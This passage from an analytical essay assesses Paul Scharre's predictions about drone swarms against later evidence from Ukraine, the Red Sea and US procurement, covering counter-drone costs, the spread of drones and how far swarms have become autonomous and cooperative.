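Scharre counted machine guns among the cheaper ways to stop drones. *The Coming Swarm Might Be Dead on Arrival* (Shmuel, 2018) went further, arguing that computer-aimed guns could defeat swarms at a fraction of the attacker's cost.

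Shmuel, an analyst at Israel's Dado Center, reasoned that no weapon can be cheap, fast, manoeuvrable and long-ranged at once, so a very large swarm would have to consist of slow, fragile machines flying low, like early aeroplanes. Anti-aircraft guns were deadly against low-flying aircraft in the Second World War, even though their crews aimed with crude sights or primitive radar. The cheap computing that makes swarms possible would also let a defender track many drones at once and aim unguided shells at them.

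Shmuel priced a 105 mm shell at $3,000 and military drones at $28,000 and up. At those prices, a gun crew could fire nine shells at each drone and still spend less than the attacker. He assumed that a shell would destroy any drone within 50 metres, but that distance is a guess based on how such shells affect targets on the ground.

Scharre replied in a Twitter thread quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018). He agreed that drones were vulnerable to guns but repeated his earlier argument that no single cheap drone has to survive if there are enough of them. This doesn't answer Shmuel's point about cost, because if the shells needed to destroy a drone are cheaper than the drone, sending more drones only increases the attacker's losses. Scharre's reply works if the drones arrive faster than the guns can shoot them, which depends on how many guns the defender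 has and where they are.

Guns have since worked well against drones. Ukraine uses gun trucks as its first line of defence against Shaheds and saves its Patriots for the most dangerous targets. In the Red Sea, a sailor on the destroyer USS Mason experimented with the ship's 5-inch gun against drones. Each destroyer carries 600 shells for that gun and can fire 16 to 20 a minute.

The main weakness of guns is their short range. Every base needs its own, so defending a lot of territory can be expensive even when the shells are cheap. Pettyjohn and Campbell ran a tabletop exercise about a future war over Taiwan, in which players had ample defences against the first two drone attacks on a Japanese island of less than 11 square miles, but not enough to cover air bases about 100 miles apart in the Philippines. Falling projectiles also limit the use of some guns near towns.

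Interceptor drones and guided rockets can cover more ground. In the Red Sea, F-16s used APKWS rockets effectively against drones. A US Army brigade that came under drone attack at its bases in the Middle East found the Coyote its most reliable weapon. All the prototype systems the brigade tried failed against real Iranian-made drones, although they had easily beaten imitations in tests in America. That is a reason for caution about the Merops, because if a defender needs three of them to stop one $35,000 Shahed, the attacker regains the cost advantage.

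Supply has been the bigger problem. The brigade had so few Coyotes that it moved them between its eight bases nearly every day. In June 2025 the Pentagon sent its own forces a shipment of anti-drone rockets intended for Ukraine. A year after the Red Sea ceasefire, the United States still did not have enough cheap interceptors for the war with Iran. Shmuel was right that cheap defences were possible, but armies had not bought enough of the technology he described as "already on the shelves".

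### How cheap drones spread

Scharre's sixth claim, that the technology would come from commercial industry and spread widely, describes small drones well. They rely on parts developed for hobbyists, and the Chinese company DJI has 76 percent of the commercial market, according to the Hoover Institution. The US military does not want to depend on China for weapons, so it pays far more for American drones, many of which still contain Chinese components.

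Shaheds spread mainly through governments. Iran gave drones to the Houthis and to militias in Iraq and Syria, and sold or supplied thousands to Russia, which has built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs. The United States has its own copy of the Shahed, called LUCAS, which costs $35,000 and flies about 500 miles with a 40-pound warhead. Militias also used commercial drones to help with some attacks. Pettyjohn and Campbell think militants used quadcopters to find American radars, then programmed their attack drones to fly through gaps in the radar coverage.

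Scharre expected the keenest buyers to be those with little invested in expensive ships and aircraft, which fits Iran, the Houthis and Ukraine. But Ukraine was also fighting off an invasion, which would have made any army less particular about its weapons. China fits less well, because it has a large fleet and air force and still ordered one million one-way attack drones in 2024, for delivery by 2026. Institutional habits are only one of the reasons some countries moved sooner.

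### American orders

The United States is the best place to study those habits because Pentagon leaders under both Biden and Trump have wanted cheap drones. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to quickly field thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to risk losing in combat. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* reported that Replicator had awarded contracts to more than 30 companies, three-quarters of them outside the traditional defence industry, and judged that the programme had made significant progress. Outsiders had little evidence to check that judgement against because the Pentagon kept the details secret. According to Scharre, Replicator produced only hundreds of systems.

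Scharre wrote in a 2026 article that the Army is acquiring 50,000 drones. That is little more than 1 percent of Ukraine's yearly output, even using his low figure of four million. The Pentagon has committed over $1 billion to buy 340,000 drones by 2027, or roughly $3,000 each, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. Replicator's record is a reason to doubt these plans. But the Pentagon has moved quickly before. After Robert Gates made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, it fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half.

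The war with Iran tested Scharre's 2015 hope that the United States might have the advantage in numbers. The United States used some LUCAS drones but did not have enough to match the Iranian salvos. However, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days, about twice the number of missiles and drones Iran launched. Once they had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, they relied increasingly on guided bombs, some costing less than $100,000, instead of long-range missiles at $2.6 million. Crewed aircraft can also deliver cheap weapons in large numbers, as long as they control the air.

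### The verdicts

The evidence partly supports Claim 3. Salvos have drained American stocks of interceptors, and a defender who uses missiles against cheap drones pays far more than the attacker. But most of the weapons did not get through in the Red Sea or over Israel, and even Iran's much larger attacks in 2026 did not stop American operations. The attacker's cost advantage with drones also shrinks or disappears when the defender has enough guns and cheap interceptors. All of this holds whether or not the salvos were swarms in Scharre's sense.

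Claim 6 has proved correct. Cheap drones have spread to states and armed groups across several wars, and the US military was slower than many of those states and groups to buy them in large numbers. Scharre's emphasis on commerce explains the spread of quadcopters better than that of Shaheds, which spread largely because Iran supplied them and other countries copied them.

The verdict on claim 7 is "not yet". The United States has not fielded drones in large numbers, and Replicator's failure to meet its target fits Scharre's warning about the Pentagon. In 2014 he mostly blamed the services' habits, but in his 2026 article he also blames an industry that "isn't good at building anything cheaply". Even an enthusiastic Army would have trouble getting a million drones by 2028 if American factories can't make them.

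## How autonomous and cooperative the drones have been

A salvo of drones can exhaust a defence whether people or software steer them. But the difference matters for Scharre's fourth claim, that cooperative swarms will change how forces fight, and his fifth, that large numbers of drones will need mission-level control.

People use the word "swarm" for at least four things: many drones launched together, one drone that finishes an attack alone, one person directing several drones, and drones that adapt to one another. Only the last is a swarm in Scharre's sense. All four have appeared in combat, but on very different scales.

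### Many drones launched together

Russia's Shahed raids on Ukraine are the largest attacks that have been called swarms. Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war. He says Russia mixes armed drones with decoys, varies their routes and altitudes, and sends hundreds at once, so that Ukrainian crews face too many targets and waste ammunition on decoys. Each drone generally follows a route that someone assigned to it. Veselov knows of no public evidence that Shaheds divide targets among themselves in flight or reorganise after losses. Some decoys may relay communications during complex raids, which would be a step towards cooperation.

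The 117 drones of Operation Spider's Web did not cooperate with one another. Veselov credits the operation's result to 18 months of preparation by people. The robots in the Khartiia Brigade's all-robot assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 did not cooperate either. In *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), the retired American general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan report that the pilots sat in separate places, watched shared video and timed their actions by hand, and that the machines did not communicate with one another.

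These attacks weaken the case for swarms a little. Scharre listed attacks from several directions and large-scale deception among the benefits of cooperation, and Russia gets a good deal of both by planning routes in advance. But drones following a preset plan can't respond to events, so if the defenders shoot down the one heading for a radar, no other drone takes its place.

### One drone finishing an attack alone

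Scharre wrote in June 2026 that many Ukrainian drones have terminal guidance that can steer them over the last several hundred metres if jamming breaks the link to the operator. The image-matching that lets Ukraine's long-range drones navigate without GPS also guides each drone separately.

Drones with AI-assisted targeting are still a small share of the total. Petraeus and Flanagan estimated in March 2026 that there were thousands of them, among millions that people flew remotely. In the podcast *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment put the number at about 10,000 out of 2.4 million, or 0.4 percent, apparently for 2024. He thought the number had grown a bit since. Both estimates are fairly old for a war that changes this quickly.

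Feldstein's explanation is mostly about price. The cheapest targeting systems cost around $100 but don't work very well, and a better one costs about $500, on top of roughly $400 for the drone. A unit with a fixed budget can therefore buy either one drone that can finish an attack without its pilot or two that can't. The better system is worth buying only if it at least doubles the chance of a hit, which it may do where jamming is heavy but probably won't where the pilot's link is good.

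Russia has also moved toward autonomous drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She also cited a Ukrainian analyst who counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, and who believes Russia is using the city to test its guidance software. The report does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets.

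### Jamming, and the cable that avoids it

Jamming is the main reason for this work on autonomy. Petraeus and Flanagan write that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam or spoof the control link within minutes. After that, the mission depends on what the drone can do by itself.

But jamming also makes swarms harder to build, because drones that cooperate usually have to exchange information, and an enemy can jam those exchanges too. Zak Kallenborn, a drone-warfare expert cited in To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, expects stable links between drones to be a challenge for every swarm. Flying close together helps somewhat, because a signal from a neighbouring drone is stronger than one from a pilot many kilometres away. Scharre suggested in 2015 that a swarm could use bandwidth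 when it was available and fall back on decentralised decisions when it was not. Flocking by sight would need no radio, but it is much harder than giving each drone enough software to finish its own attack, so jamming has encouraged independent drones sooner than cooperative ones.

Jamming doesn't lead inevitably to autonomy, let alone to swarms, because a pilot can control a drone through fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. The drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures. The drone has to carry the cable, which can also snag or break. The pilot keeps control to the end, so the army still needs a pilot for the drone.

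### One person directing several drones

The clearest recent case is the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, which was among the first units to use group control regularly for supply missions, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November. An operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission.

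For most of the flight, this is close to the mission-level control Scharre described, although the ministry doesn't mention any drone changing its behaviour in response to another. The ministry says the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month. But it is promoting the technology and doesn't say how many drones or operators the battalion had before and after, so some of the increase may have come from having more of them.

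### Drones that adapt to one another

Militaries had tried swarming before Ukraine. In 2016 the United States launched more than 100 small drones from three fighter jets, and the Defense Department said the drones had made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation. In 2021 Israeli officials told local media that they had used a swarm to find and attack militants in Gaza. To Vima notes that the Israeli military does not seem to have discussed swarming since, and that some experts suspect technical problems.

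The best-documented use of cooperating drones in combat is by Ukrainian units with software from the start-up Swarmer. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a typical group of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, run by a planner, a navigator and an operator. The operator sets the search area, reviews targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and orders or aborts the strike. The software then times each bomber's attack based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs. The bombers continue until the software detects that the target has been destroyed. The operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, to give the enemy less to interfere with.

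This just barely meets Scharre's definition. The drones divide up a task and adjust to one another, and a person sets the goal. The crew also fits his 2015 suggestion that people could split control of a swarm by function, with one person approving the use of force.

Group sizes are easy to exaggerate because the figures for combat, tests and software capacity differ widely. Most combat missions use three drones. Some units have flown eight in combat, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Tests have reached 25, and Swarmer designed the software to manage up to 690.

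Mission counts are less certain still. In 2025, a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used Swarmer's system more than 100 times in about a year. The company's total was then over 10,000 missions. A year later, *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) put it at more than 100,000 since April 2024. This is a company figure, as Alex Fink is Swarmer's president. If each of the roughly 90,000 missions added in that year had used three drones, Swarmer's software would have flown more than 20,000 drones a month, about a tenth of the 200,000 remotely controlled drones that Petraeus and Flanagan estimate are launched in Ukraine monthly. That would be a remarkable share, because other writers still describe the use of such software as small in scale. However, Fink and Westlake say only that the software "supported" the missions, which could include flights by a single drone.

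### Whether Ukraine already has swarms

Fink and Westlake's article, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), includes the statement that Ukraine "already uses drone swarm systems". The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* reports that analysts see Ukraine as the first to use swarm technology consistently in combat. But Veselov says that neither side has used swarms at scale.

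Veselov accepts that Swarmer's system shows "elements of real swarm behavior", since the drones can share out roles and react to losses without a separate command for each decision. But he objects that even 25 drones are far short of hundreds operating across a large area. He says Russia uses large numbers of drones without coordinating them, while Ukraine has achieved some coordination but only among small numbers. In his view, a swarm becomes strategically important only when one army can coordinate drones in large numbers.

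Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, set a much stricter standard for swarming. After interviewing at least a hundred experts, they said they had seen no true swarming anywhere. By their standard, a swarm has no central controller and its drones must agree on a shared picture of events, so better AI in each drone would not be enough. Their article came out shortly before the reports on Swarmer, but a group of three drones that waits for an operator's order would probably not have changed their minds.

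Fink and Bates both have a financial interest in the question. Fink's company sells swarm software and benefits if buyers believe that swarms exist. Bates's company sells the kind of underlying software she says real swarms still lack. Veselov's distinction between cooperation and scale is more useful for judging Scharre's forecast, because Scharre defined swarms loosely enough to include three drones but predicted a change in warfare.

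The value of a large swarm is still debated. In the CSIS report *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) argues that swarms could make attacking possible again if commanders paired them with a clear operational concept. He explores how US forces might use them in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea. These cases are hypothetical, and no army has yet used a swarm to break through a front.

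### Did Ukraine's pilots refute the fifth claim?

Scharre warned in 2015 that steering each machine remotely would require many people and slow operations down. In an interview with AFCEA, he said he wanted to move from one operator per vehicle to one operator for many. In *How swarming will change warfare* (2018), he expected swarms to free military power from personnel limits.

Ukraine instead built drones by the million, and its pilots mostly flew them one at a time. This was practical because an attack drone makes one short flight, after which its pilot can launch another. The number of pilots needed therefore depends on how many drones are in the air at once, which is a tiny fraction of the number a country makes in a year. At 200,000 launches a month, pilots launch about 6,700 drones a day. If each pilot flew five a day, about 1,300 pilots would be enough. Five is only a guess, but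 even if support crews, rest and losses multiplied the requirement by ten, it would come to about 13,000 people, in a war between armies of hundreds of thousands.

Feldstein says Ukraine uses drones to fill gaps in a front line that it has too few soldiers to hold. Giving every drone its own pilot takes more people than a working swarm would, but Ukraine did not have a working swarm on any scale, so its alternative to using pilots was to put more men in trenches.

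A defender of Scharre could argue that he meant large numbers operating together, and he has a point there. In a 2017 Army interview (Roght 2017, *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*), he said that one person can direct only a single-digit number of machines individually, but could command a thousand as easily as 50 by giving orders to the swarm as a whole. Nobody has refuted this. Russia flies hundreds of Shaheds at once without giving each one a pilot, but they follow assigned routes, so even these raids don't need machines that work out their own movements.

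Scharre correctly predicted that drones would take a lot of labour to operate. This helps explain why the Da Vinci Wolves want one operator to handle several cargo drones, and why Swarmer has customers. It is less clear that today's small swarms save labour. A swarm that needs three people for three drones is no improvement on three lone pilots, although ordinary crews may also include more than a pilot. Groups of 25 or 100 drones would save much more labour, but they have not reached the front.

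### "Here", or decades away

Scharre's later remarks seem to place robot swarms further in the future than his early ones did. In January 2015 he wrote in Defense News that robot swarms were "here". In 2017 he used the phrase "in the coming years", in October 2025 he spoke of "the next several decades", and in June 2026 he wrote of "tomorrow's intelligent swarms".

The 2015 article was about demonstrations such as the Navy's boats on the James River. That same year, Scharre told a conference that the US military was far from fully autonomous vehicles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Future of Autonomy Isn't Autonomous*. These are consistent, because a group of boats can coordinate while a sailor supervises it.

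In the 2017 interview with Roght, Scharre used the phrase to describe software that could control an aircraft or ground vehicle better than a person can, not swarms. He had begun the same thought with "Thirty years from now", so the phrase is also a poor guide to dates. He spoke of the Air Force's air-launched swarms as having already happened.

In October 2025, when an interviewer on the 80,000 Hours podcast asked for longer-term visions, Scharre described a shift to "swarming warfare", with large numbers of networked drones in the air, on land, at sea and underwater. He also said that the drones in Ukraine were not really working together "in any way", which was too strong, because the reports on Swarmer had appeared the month before. His 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs again discusses thousands of drones reacting in real time. In it he expected greater autonomy and closer coordination "soon",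 but gave no date for the large swarms.

Scharre was mostly talking about different things and probably didn't change his mind about the technology, but his emphasis changed with the occasion. Swarms sound closest in the articles that urge the Pentagon to act, and furthest away in a long conversation about the future of war. A reader of the 2015 articles, one of which warned that there was "not a moment to lose", would hardly have guessed that swarm warfare might take until the 2040s or later.

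### The verdicts

Claim 4 has not come true yet. Small groups of drones that adapt to one another have fought in Ukraine, which goes beyond anything Scharre could cite in 2014. But the attacks that changed the fighting relied on piloted drones, assigned routes and careful planning by people. Larger swarms remain possible, and the timescale Scharre gave in 2025 leaves decades for them to appear.

Events have contradicted claim 5 as Scharre stated it. Ukraine did not need mission-level control to use drones in enormous numbers, because it could find enough pilots. Scharre was right that piloting every drone uses up scarce people, and armies are now trying to reduce how many they need, but he was wrong to think this would make using so many drones impractical.
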